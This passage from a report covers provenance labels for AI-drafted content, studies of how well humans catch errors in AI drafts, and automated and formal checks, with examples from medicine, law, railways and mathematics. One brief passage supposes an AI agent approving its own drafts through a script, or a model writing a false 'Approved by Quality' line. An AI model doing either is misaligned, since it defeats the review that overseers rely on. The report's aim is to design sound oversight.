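One early user has the guide running in two German practices with about ten doctors, according to Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), an account of a developers' meeting. Malte Sussdorff of cognovis explained that software turns speech into text and replaces details that could identify the patient, then a language model suggests entries for the record. A doctor approves them, and the software saves them with Provenance attached. Sussdorff said adding the guide took about an hour of planning with an AI agent and a day of implementation. Adding it may therefore take less work than it sounds, at least for a firm that controls its own software.

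He is also building a small "AI assisted" mark that appears beside each affected field, and doctors can click it to see the Provenance. The mark shows only the origin. That should be enough inside these practices, because their software saves nothing until a doctor has approved it. But that rule isn't sent with the data, so a specialist elsewhere who receives the entry will see only that AI was involved, unless the Provenance is sent too and names the doctor.

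The meeting also showed that the guide doesn't cover chains of AI systems. Suppose the speech software transcribes "fifty milligrams" when the doctor said "fifteen", and the language model correctly copies the 50. If the record names only the language model, an investigator would look for the error in the wrong system. Sussdorff's team avoids this by saving the transcript as a separate item, with its own label and Provenance, before the next step uses it.

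### Content credentials and source types

Publishers of images, video and documents have their own ways to record origin. The best known is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. A content credential is a signed list of statements about a file, such as which tool created it and what edits followed. The signing tool also adds a fingerprint of the file, like the one that ties an approval to an exact text.

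A reader can use the signature to check who made the statements and whether the file has changed since signing, but not whether the statements are true. If someone signed a pump procedure that listed a torque of 65, the credential would prove only that the procedure listed 65 when they signed it.

C2PA records the type of origin with terms from the IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. The IPTC term "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" covers content made by a generative AI model, and "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" covers a mixture, such as a photograph with an AI-made sky. The closest term to review is "humanEdits", for work that a person has altered with non-generative tools. An organisation that uses these terms still needs its own field for review status, because a designer can crop a picture without checking what it shows, and an approver can read every line of a procedure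 and change nothing.

AI agents' logs could use the same protection against tampering. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few reported records designed to reveal later changes. The survey is selective, and 17 of the works are unrefereed preprints, so other systems may do better. The survey also distinguishes what influenced an answer from what supports it. For example, a log may show that the AI system opened the pump manual before writing step 11. That is useful provenance, but a reviewer still has to check whether the page gives 65 for this pump.

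### When human review removes a public label

Under EU law, whether AI-generated text must be labelled sometimes depends on whether it was reviewed. When an organisation uses AI to generate or alter text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires it to disclose that the text is artificially generated or manipulated. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Review alone is therefore not enough for the exemption.

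Under the Act as adopted, the duty applies from 2 August 2026. It could well cover a council's public report on its staffing. It wouldn't cover an internal pump procedure, because that isn't published to inform the public. The exemption covers only text. Article 50(4) has a separate rule for deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video), and human review doesn't remove the duty to disclose them.

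The article doesn't list what counts as evidence of review. The first draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice on labelling AI content, published in December 2025, set out what organisations that use the exemption should document: who holds editorial responsibility, what measures and staff they have for review, when the review and approval took place, and which final version they approved. This was an early draft, but a publisher would need most of these facts anyway to answer a regulator's question. They closely match the details that the factory records when it approves a procedure.

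The exemption makes separate fields more useful inside the organisation. A publisher can lawfully run a reviewed article without telling readers that AI was involved. But if it also deletes the origin of its articles from its own files, it can't find the others from the same AI system when one turns out to contain an invented quotation.

### Making software act on the status

A status field that people can ignore or change freely doesn't control how an item is used. The software has to check the field before publishing, retrieving or displaying the item.

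An imported document without a status should start as unreviewed, even if it looks official. The software should take the status from the status field, never from the text. A language model can easily write "Approved by Quality" at the top of a draft, because many of the documents it learned from have a line like that.

The software's permissions have to prevent an AI agent's account from approving anything, because the agent might not follow a prompt that tells it not to. The same restriction has to apply to any other program the agent can operate, because otherwise the agent could approve a document by running a script.

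Search should return only approved, current items by default. The program has to apply this filter before it passes text to the model, because leaving the choice to the model is riskier: labels on retrieved records had mixed effects in the tests by Chen and colleagues. An engineer who wants to see drafts can switch the filter off and get results with their status shown. If no approved procedure exists, a mechanic's search should return a notice that none exists instead of the nearest draft.

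Retrieval programs usually cut documents into short passages and store their own copies of them. Each passage needs the document's status and version, and these copies must be updated when the document is withdrawn. Otherwise the document system may show version 3 as withdrawn while the assistant still quotes step 11 from it.

Puustinen (2026) describes a small version of this arrangement on a page hosted by Microsoft. At a hackathon with a customer, Eggis Pharma, he worked on an assistant that summarises meetings. A summary enters the searchable knowledge base only after a project owner approves it. The assistant lacks permission to publish, so its drafts go to a holding area. The original transcript goes to a separate archive that nobody can alter. The reviewer sees the summary beside its source and can approve it, edit and then approve it, or reject it with reasons.

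Keeping the summaries out of search matters because a meeting summary can easily present a suggestion as a decision. If somebody said "we could move the launch to May" and the summary reads "launch moved to May", a colleague who searches for the launch date a month later will find what looks like an agreed plan.

If the project owner doesn't respond in time, the system passes the request to a backup approver. The summary remains a proposal until a person approves it. The log records the time, the model version and a fingerprint of the prompt. A fingerprint can show that two summaries came from the same prompt, but nobody can read the prompt from it, so the organisation should also keep the prompt.

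Two parts of the design need more care in a drug factory. The factory's rules forbid people from approving their own words, but the design lets an approver edit a summary and then approve it. Puustinen also wants approval to take a single click, but a click alone doesn't show that anyone compared the summary with the transcript. He reports no measurements, so the example shows how to build an approval gate but not how many errors it stops.

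### Lost labels and readers' reactions

Most labels are stored beside the text rather than in it, so they are easy to lose. A doctor who copies an AI-written conclusion into a new note doesn't copy the AIAST code with it. Many websites remove a picture's hidden data when someone uploads it, which can remove its content credential too. The HL7 guide doesn't yet cover HL7's older formats, v2 and CDA, so a label could also be lost when a record is converted for a hospital that still uses them.

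Software can't prevent all of this, but an organisation can make a lost label less harmful. The factory can print the document's number and version on every page, so that a mechanic with a loose sheet can look up the procedure's current status. A printed "approved" is less useful, because it stays on the sheet after the factory withdraws the procedure.

Labels that reach readers can have unwanted effects. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed people in the US and the UK news headlines with and without an "AI-generated" label. People rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third the size of the effect of labelling a headline "false". Many readers seem to have taken the label about origin as information about review, assuming that AI had written the whole article without human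 supervision.

Naming a human reviewer may not remove readers' distrust of AI output. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave people identical medical advice and varied only its stated source. People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when the label named AI, even if it also named a physician. But Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found that labelling policy arguments as AI-written did not make them less persuasive, although most participants believed the label. The effect of a label therefore probably depends on the subject and on what readers think the AI did.

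HL7 left labels optional in its older build because of this kind of problem, warning that they might have "adverse effects" in some uses. The later decision to require them seems right for the data, since a hospital can't recall AI output unless it can find it. Which labels to show each reader is a separate choice. The mechanic at the pump mainly needs to know that the procedure is approved, current and meant for this model, while the engineer who investigates a leak also needs to know that an AI system wrote step 11.

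## What human reviewers check and what they miss

The factory issued version 3 of the pump procedure with the wrong torque because the reviewer only skimmed step 11. A methodical reviewer would probably have caught the error, but medical studies suggest that many people who review AI drafts check less than they think.

### Checking a draft claim by claim

A reviewer who reads a draft from start to finish mostly learns whether it reads well. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of software that helps write medical notes in *For the record*. Overall quality ratings did not consistently match the notes' safety, and notes scored higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy.

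It is better to split the draft into claims and check each one. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026), which describes a system for writing scientific papers with AI, counts any sentence or clause that asserts something of substance as a claim and leaves out linking phrases. The pump instruction "Tighten the four casing bolts to 65 newton metres, working diagonally" contains at least three claims, covering the number of bolts, the torque and the order. A reviewer who knows that the pump has four bolts can easily approve the whole sentence without checking the torque or the order.

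The reviewer then traces each claim to its source. For the torque, that means opening the manual and checking that the page gives this figure for this pump model and that the edition is current. An earlier document about the same job is a poor substitute, even if an expert wrote it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated audit of 98 clinicians' notes against transcripts of the consultations, which found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The standard was strict, since a good short note can leave things out. But a reviewer who checked an AI note against a clinician's note, instead of the transcript, would treat the clinician's mistakes as correct.

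To find what is missing, the reviewer needs a separate list of what the document should contain. Purolea's owner had no such list. The reviewer can draw one up from the manual and the site's rules, preferably before reading the draft. For a seal replacement, the list might include isolating the power, draining the pump, the part numbers, the torque and a leak test.

Omissions are common enough to justify the effort of looking for them. In three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of errors in AI-written clinical notes. Invented content is rarer but more often serious. O'Kane and colleagues report invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions affecting 3.45% of transcript sentences. About 44% of the inventions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

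A draft can also agree with its sources but be wrong for the place where people will use it. The manual doesn't mention the factory's power-isolation form, or that the site stocks only one of the two gaskets the manual lists. In medicine, Fox and colleagues found that two of three commercial note-writing products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The text reads like any other examination record, but anyone who knows the patient was on the phone can see it must be wrong.

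Finally, the reviewer records what they checked. A single tick for the whole procedure hides the fact that nobody opened the manual for step 11. Jha and colleagues keep a record for each claim instead. A shortened version for the pump, with invented page numbers, might look like this:

```
claim       Step 11: tighten casing bolts to 65 newton metres
class       grounded fact
source      manual, page 31
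result      rejected: page 31 covers the larger model;
            page 28 gives 45 for this pump
checked by  second reviewer, 4 March, 14:20
```

A reviewer who corrects a claim should check whether it is repeated elsewhere in the document. In the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues examined, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. If the pump procedure repeats the torque in a summary table, correcting only step 11 would leave the mechanic with two different torque figures.

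### Four labels for claims

Before the reviewer sees a draft, Paper Pilot's AI model labels every claim in it with one of four classes. The pump examples here are invented.

| Class | What it means | Example from the pump draft | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded fact | A source directly supports the claim | "Tighten the bolts to 65 newton metres (manual, page 31)" | Opens page 31 and checks which pump it covers |
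| Inference | The claim follows from the evidence, but no source states it | "Allow three hours for the job" | Decides whether the reasoning holds at this site |
| Assumption | The draft needs the claim, but nobody has verified it | "The store has the standard gasket" | Asks the storekeeper |
| Placeholder | Necessary information is missing | "Complete isolation form [number needed]" | Finds the number |

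The placeholder would have helped with version 2 of the procedure, which left out the form's number without any sign of a gap. The label on step 11 would have helped less, because a model that misreads the manual will probably label its mistake a grounded fact and cite the page it misread. The reviewer can use the label to find the page but still has to check it. Jha and colleagues treat the labels as advice for the same reason. The paper's human author, whom they call the manuscript owner, has to confirm that the list covers every claim and that each source supports its claim. They leave it to future work to measure how often the owner disagrees with the labels.

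Their rule on edits is worth copying. An edit must not turn an assumption into a fact unless somebody classifies the claim again. Without this rule, "we assume the store has the standard gasket" can become "the store has the standard gasket" when someone asks the AI system to shorten the text, and the next reader has no reason to check whether it's true.

Paper Pilot also treats what the manuscript owner tells it as grounded, which would be risky in a factory. The rule is reasonable for the name of the target journal, which the owner decides anyway. But if the maintenance manager typed a torque value from memory, the same rule would label it grounded. A factory should reserve that label for claims backed by a controlled document.

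Jha and colleagues tested whether such rules change what a model writes. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, four real papers and asked for a literature review on six subtopics, with a citation for each. Two of the subtopics were not covered by any of the papers. Without the rules, the models invented up to 25% of their citations and never pointed out a gap. With rules that limited them to the four papers and allowed placeholders, they invented none and marked the gaps. They tested 90 drafts on three sets of papers. No human reviewers took part, so the test doesn't show whether marking the gaps helps reviewers do a better job.

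### What an approver needs

An approver has to know the subject well enough to notice when a fluent sentence is absurd. In one study that O'Kane and colleagues describe, a patient was supposed to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day, but the speech software wrote "a minimum of ten minutes". An orthodontist should catch that error, which a proofreader would probably miss.

The approver also needs the authority to refuse, and a refusal must stand even when production is waiting. If a manager can easily overrule the approver, the manager is the real approver and should sign. US drug rules address this by giving the decision to a separate quality control unit.

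Reviewers also need access to the sources and the whole document. In one of Fox and colleagues' checks, a physician looked at ten claimed omissions to decide whether they were real, but eight of the items showed only part of the note. The physician declined to answer two of those eight, and wrote beside one that they would need to see more of the note. An approver who sees only the changed step has the same problem.

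Hurried approvers miss context even when they have the documents. The same physician graded the importance of 24 facts in just under eight minutes. A program had graded ten of these facts as critical and found them missing from a note. The physician at first agreed with only one of those ten grades, but agreed with six after seeing the program's reasoning. For example, a patient's cough seemed unimportant until the physician considered it alongside findings in the calf. Together, these can be signs of a blood clot in the lung. Some of the change may have been deference, because the physician by then knew the program's grades.

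Finally, the approver should be independent of whoever prompted the AI system. That person knows what they meant to ask for, so they tend to assume the answer addresses it, and they usually want the job finished. Paper Pilot does not meet this condition, because the manuscript owner supplies the material, directs the drafting and approves the result. A journal's referees normally review a scientific paper afterwards, but a pump procedure goes to the workshop without that later check. Fox and colleagues had a similar problem because their physician was also an author of the study. They disclosed this, hid the programs' answers from the physician in some of the checks, and had a clinician outside the study apply their grading rules to 12 other findings. Nine of that clinician's grades matched the existing ones, and the other three differed by one step.

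### What a lawyer's signature means

Courts have long relied on named approvers. In US federal courts, a lawyer signs each filing, certifying that after a reasonable inquiry they believe its legal arguments have a proper basis. CNA's *Sullivan & Cromwell law firm apologizes for AI 'hallucinations' in court filing* notes that lawyers may use AI but have an ethical duty to ensure that what they submit is accurate.

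The prestigious New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion on 9 April 2026 in a bankruptcy case about the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Global Holdings. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). Boies Schiller Flexner, an opposing firm, found the errors. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, apologised to the judge in a letter dated 18 April.

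The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the main part of the letter, in which Dietderich described two safeguards. The firm had policies and compulsory training on the use of AI, but whoever prepared the motion did not follow the policies. The firm also had a general procedure for reviewing legal citations, which missed the AI system's errors and others that people seem to have made.

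Dietderich did not explain why the citation review failed. A case that doesn't exist is about the easiest error to catch, because a search for it finds nothing. So probably nobody looked up that citation, perhaps because the motion was urgent or because each person assumed someone else had checked it. The errors made by hand also suggest that convincing AI prose was not the only problem. When the firm rechecked its other filings in the case, it found no more AI errors but some clerical ones, including a citation that confused a section of the Code with a court rule. Its lawyers could evidently find small mistakes once they had a reason to expect them.

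Boies Schiller had a reason to check its opponent's citations, because a false one would embarrass the other side. The firm had also been caught with AI errors in its own filing the year before, so its lawyers may have known what to look for. In a factory, no opponent benefits from finding a wrong torque value, and a reviewer who reports one delays the job and gets no reward.

Courts have held individual lawyers responsible when checks fail. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. A judge in another Delaware court ordered a lawyer to pay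 $2,500 for failing to verify a brief but did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

An approver should therefore be able to refuse a document that arrives too late to check. The local counsel shared fully in the duty to check but had almost no time to do it. A factory that sends procedures for signature ten minutes before a shift starts puts its approver in the same position.

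### Twenty physicians and eighteen messages

A signature doesn't show how well the signer checked the item. Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians check AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician got 18 messages from fictitious patients, with an AI-drafted reply to each that they could edit and "send".

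Four of the drafts contained significant errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when the child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

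Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Five noticed the problem with the reply about the child.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A clinic that counted edits as proof of review would have classed those physicians as careful.

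The physicians also judged the risk poorly. Nineteen of the 20 sent at least one reply with an error in it, yet in a survey afterwards 75% agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 70% that they were accurate and 90% that they were trustworthy. Reviewers' opinions of an AI system are therefore weak evidence of its safety.

This was a small study in which no real patient was at risk, and people may be more careful when one is. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the results can't show how many would have missed the signs of ketoacidosis when writing the reply themselves. Tired doctors also make that kind of mistake without AI. The failure to catch the misspelled medicine is easier to attribute to the review, because the physicians only had to notice a mistake in the text they were given.

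### Why people check machines too little

Automation bias would explain much of this result. Checking always takes effort but only occasionally finds a fault. A reviewer who has checked thirty procedures in a row against the manual and found every figure correct will be tempted to skip the thirty-first. Biro and colleagues think something similar may have happened in their study, because 14 of the 18 drafts were fine and complacency tends to grow with a system's reliability.

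A reliable system needs less checking than an unreliable one, so checking less is not always a mistake. It becomes a bias when people check less than the remaining risk calls for. They usually can't tell when they have reached that point, because they don't know about the errors they miss.

If complacency grows with reliability, a better model could make its reviewers worse. The share of drafts that go out with an error is:

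escaped errors = share of drafts with an error × share of those errors that reviewers miss

Suppose 20% of a model's drafts contain an error and reviewers miss 40% of these, so 8% of all drafts pass review with an error. A better model makes errors in only 5% of drafts, but reviewers relax and miss 80% of these, so 4% of all drafts pass with an error. Fewer errors get through, but reviewers now stop only one faulty draft in every 100 drafts, down from 12, so a manager would be wrong to credit the improvement to review. These figures are invented, and real reviewers may not relax this much.

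Medical Economics lists some other explanations for the physicians' misses. A physician may assume that the draft says what they would have written, a form of confirmation bias. A plausible diagnosis, such as a stomach bug, can also stop them from considering another one. Fatigue makes all of this worse. 80% of the physicians agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, but the drafts may also have spared them some of the thinking that would have caught the error.

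### What other reviewers have caught

Fox and colleagues collected other published figures on how well people find errors in clinical text. Bedi and colleagues measured how many omissions clinicians found when they had the source document beside them. Shen and colleagues tested radiologists on text with missing words. MEDEC, a set of clinical texts with physician-labelled errors, includes results for two physicians who judged whether each text contained an error.

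| Reviewers and task | Result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians looking for omissions, with the source beside them | Found 50.4% | Fox and colleagues consider this an optimistic upper limit |
| Twelve radiologists looking for missing words | Found 42% to 92%, with an average of 61.8% | An easier task, because the remaining text shows that something is missing |
| Two physicians judging whether a text contains an error | 81% and 69% of judgements correct | Not a catch rate, because passing a correct text also scores |

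Most of these reviewers did better than the physicians in Biro's study, but they were being tested on finding errors and presumably knew there were errors to find. A clinician with a full inbox has less reason to suspect any particular draft. Even in these tests, the clinicians with the source beside them missed about half of the omissions.

Researchers disagree about whether omissions are harder to catch than other errors. O'Kane and colleagues argue that omissions may be particularly difficult, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as objective errors, between a quarter and a third of each. That comparison is weak because it rests on only four faulty drafts. The signs of ketoacidosis also seem to have been in the patient's own short message. Finding an allergy that a draft left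 out is harder when the reviewer has to search a forty-page record, so O'Kane and colleagues are probably right about longer documents.

Reviewers don't always agree on what counts as an error. In a study by an AI vendor that Fox and colleagues cite, ten outside clinicians judged whether the problems a program had flagged were real. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. When experts differ this much, a catch rate also depends on who decided what the errors were. This is less of a problem for errors such as a wrong torque value, which reviewers can check against the manual.

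### An older study with a better result

O'Kane and colleagues also report that human review cut the share of speech-recognised notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. If the reviewers added no errors of their own, they fixed about seven in eight of the affected notes. This is much more encouraging than the result for Biro's physicians, who missed two thirds of the faulty drafts.

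The figures probably come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents*, a study of notes dictated with the help of speech recognition software and professional transcriptionists. If so, "human review" was quite different from a doctor glancing at a draft between patients, because transcriptionists are employed to correct text and can normally check each sentence in order against the recording.

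Dictation errors were probably easier to see as well, because when speech software mishears a word, the result is often nonsense that readers notice. A language model's error usually fits its sentence, as the advice about a stomach bug did. A doctor who dictates has also already decided what to say, so the reviewer only has to restore it. But an AI reply to a patient contains judgements that no doctor has made yet, and the reviewer has to make them.

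The high error rate may also have helped. When nearly two thirds of notes contain a serious error, a reviewer finds one every few minutes and has good reason to keep looking. Reviewers get much less practice at finding errors when an AI system is usually right.

The two results also measure different things, as one is the share of notes that still had an error after review and the other is the share of planted errors that physicians missed. The older result is good evidence that trained people with the source and enough time can correct machine-made text. It provides little evidence of what happens when an organisation adds AI drafts to a doctor's inbox and counts the doctor's click as a review.

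### Making reviewers look

Telling people to check AI output is the cheapest remedy, but it can fail. Sullivan & Cromwell had policies, training and a second review, and false citations still reached the judge. One case can't show that training is useless, because nobody reports the filings in which it worked. But an organisation shouldn't count a policy as a check unless it can see whether people follow it.

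Showing the source beside each claim saves the reviewer from searching for the page. Clinicians in Bedi's study who had this display scored no higher than 50.4% on omissions, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the display helped. Source links should help more with wrong figures than with omissions, because they lead only to material the draft used. The display also has to show enough of the page. If it highlights "65" in the manual beside "65" in step 11, the reviewer will see that they match and move on. The reviewer also needs to see the heading above the figure, which names the larger pump.

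An organisation can also plant errors in some drafts and count how many its reviewers catch, as Biro and colleagues did. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage. The count also gives an estimate of the real errors that reviewers miss:

real errors present ≈ real errors found × (planted errors ÷ planted errors found)

If reviewers catch four of ten planted errors and also find six real ones, there were probably about 15 real errors, and the reviewers missed about nine. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, and it works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Realistic errors are difficult to make. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from 126 clinical notes, and 55 of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer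 read naturally. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the procedure reaches a mechanic.

Reviewers might also be more careful if they knew that some drafts contained planted errors. Biro's study doesn't settle this, because each physician did a single exercise under the same conditions, so the researchers could not see whether anyone improved after hearing what they had missed.

Another approach is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI draft. A doctor might read the message about the sick child and write "needs to be seen today". A draft about a stomach bug would then contradict the doctor's own note. This should help reviewers catch a plausible wrong diagnosis, but it wouldn't help them catch a misspelled medicine. It also takes up some of the time the draft saved, and a busy doctor may start recording "routine" every time.

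The physician in Fox's study first graded the 24 facts without seeing the program's grades, and disagreed with it on 15. After seeing the program's grades and reasoning, they changed five of their own grades and kept the other ten. One physician's answers can't show that grading first leads to better decisions. But if the physician had seen the program's grades from the start, nobody would have known about the 15 disagreements.

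## What automated checks and AI reviewers can settle

A program can compare every figure in a pump procedure with a table of the manufacturer's values in under a second, and it checks the thirty-first procedure as thoroughly as the first. It would have caught the torque of 65 newton metres in step 11 if somebody had entered the right value for this pump in the table. Most automated checks depend on a similar condition. Each reliably tests something narrow, so an organisation has to know what was tested before it treats a pass as a reason to approve anything.

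### What a pass proves

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and links | A document and a template | Missing fields, badly formed entries, dead links | A wrong number in the right format, or a working link to the wrong page |
| Rules and consistency | Data and explicit rules | Entries that break a rule | Errors that no rule covers or that a faulty rule allows |
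| Tests | A program and cases with known answers | Cases where the program gives a different answer | Failures on cases nobody tried |
| Formal proof | A precise statement and a proof written for a computer to check | Acceptance, or the step that fails | A statement that differs from the intended one |
| Judgement by an AI model | The item, often its sources, and instructions | Comments, a score or a verdict | Hard to predict, but often omissions |

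The first four rows run from the weakest guarantee to the strongest. Suppose the factory has a program that converts newton metres to foot-pounds. A format check shows that it returns a number with a unit. A rule check can confirm that the result is smaller than the input, as it always should be. A test shows that 45 newton metres comes out as 33.2 foot-pounds, and a formal proof can show that the formula is right for every possible input. But if someone types in 65 instead of 45, the program will correctly return 47.9, and the mechanic will overtighten the bolts.

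An AI model's judgement doesn't fit into this order. It can cover questions that nobody has turned into a rule, such as whether step 9 would confuse a new mechanic. But a pass from an AI model proves nothing definite, so its value depends on how often such models have caught errors of that kind before.

### Checking railway data against formal rules

In 2019 a French high-speed train took a turnout at 165 km/h where the limit was 100. It was running under ETCS, the European system that sends trains their speed limits and permission to proceed. French investigators later recommended checking ETCS data with testing and formal proof. In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) describe how their company, CLEARSY, is combining such checks with a language model.

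In this design, a signalling engineer asks in plain language for a change, such as a different gradient on one route. The model queries the database and proposes an exact edit. A solver, a program that tests whether data satisfy logical conditions, then checks the rules that the edit affects. It returns a pass or a counterexample, such as two pieces of equipment that are too close together. The model explains the result, the engineer decides whether to confirm the edit, and a log stores the proposal with the solver's result.

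This loop is still a plan. So far the model, Claude, has mostly written rules and file-reading programs, and people review what it writes. The checks already run on databases from a training simulator. The solver first rejects data with broken references, such as a link to a track segment that doesn't exist, and then applies the rules. Lecomte and Germain tried 42 rules on a dataset with planted violations. Seven rules failed, each matching a planted violation, and 28 passed. The other seven had nothing to check, for example because the dataset contained no equipment of that type. The solver reports these seven separately, which is sensible because a manager who saw "35 passed" would think the data had passed more checks than it had.

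They also report one case in which the software stopped a faulty file from Claude. The file was well formed and survived being read and written back, but the simulator rejected it because it lacked a required fingerprint. This supports using several layers of checks, but it is little evidence of whether the rules would catch a dangerous speed limit, since the fault had nothing to do with the track.

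### How a wrong rule lets errors through

One of the rules concerns balises, which are devices on the track that send data to passing trains. Balises in the same group must be at least 5 metres apart. The solver stores distances in hundredths of a metre, so for positions x₁ and x₂ on the same track segment the rule is:

|x₁ − x₂| ≥ 500

If the author forgets the conversion and writes 5, the rule requires a gap of only 5 centimetres, so two balises a metre apart will pass. The solver's result is correct, because the balises do satisfy the rule as written. Some early drafts of the distance rules contained unconverted values, which CLEARSY's team found and corrected.

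Engineers usually notice a rule that is too strict because it rejects good data, but a rule that is too lenient lets the same error through unnoticed on every railway line that uses it. CLEARSY therefore has someone who did not write the rules compare each one with the clause it came from. Testing rules on data with planted violations also helps. For example, a pair of balises one metre apart would expose a spacing rule that is too lenient. Lecomte and Germain have not published how many wrong rules their reviewers find.

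A correct rule can also leave a gap. This one compares only balises on the same segment, so it misses two that sit close together on either side of a boundary. An extra rule is planned to catch these. Of the 147 rules in the relevant specifications, the software could check 43 from the track data, and the team had written 22 of those. It had also added 60 rules of its own, mostly for internal consistency. Track data that passed every rule would therefore have been checked against only about 15% of the official ones.

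### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Formal proof is most developed in mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes out a statement and every step towards it, and a program checks that each step follows. Authors can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry". In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reported that none of the proofs contained "sorry". OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

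The next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays a company representative's statement to Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. That is somewhat less than the 58% or so without a Lean version, perhaps because OpenAI counts some of those as verified.

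The following day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, hypotheses and citations. It said its internal audit had found the problems. The faulty argument presumably had no complete Lean version, because the wrong sign would have made it fail.

In October, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* noted that nobody outside OpenAI had yet verified the claims, and the advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them. The three withdrawals don't give an error rate for the other 719 manuscripts, because it isn't clear how many of those the audit covered. OpenAI keeps earlier versions public when it corrects a manuscript, so readers can see what changed.

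In this report, a manuscript without a Lean proof is still a draft. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had acknowledged in February that the correctness of research-level proofs is "hard to establish without expert review". The Association for Human Mathematics objected that this review would begin only after hundreds of texts were out. The complaint seems fair, since OpenAI chose how many to release and left much of the checking to others.

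A mathematician still needs to check that the formal statement in a Lean proof matches the manuscript's claim. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but types "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean will accept a correct proof of that trivial statement, even though it doesn't prove the original claim.

Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that other people had already published, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. The site's owner used "open" to mean that he knew of no solution, but the manager took it to mean that nobody did. If the ten proofs were valid, a proof checker would have accepted them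 even though they weren't new.

### Planted errors in research papers

Most organisations can't write formal proofs about their documents, so many ask a second AI model to review what the first one wrote. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general AI models and two commercial review tools. His first set of errors was too easy, so he made it harder by deleting important text as well as altering it. Another AI model judged whether each system's comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked its decisions.

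| System | Planted errors found, out of 100 | Comments made on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 125 |

Pooling every system's comments raised the total to 93. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful referee would ask whether the authors had left out unwelcome results.

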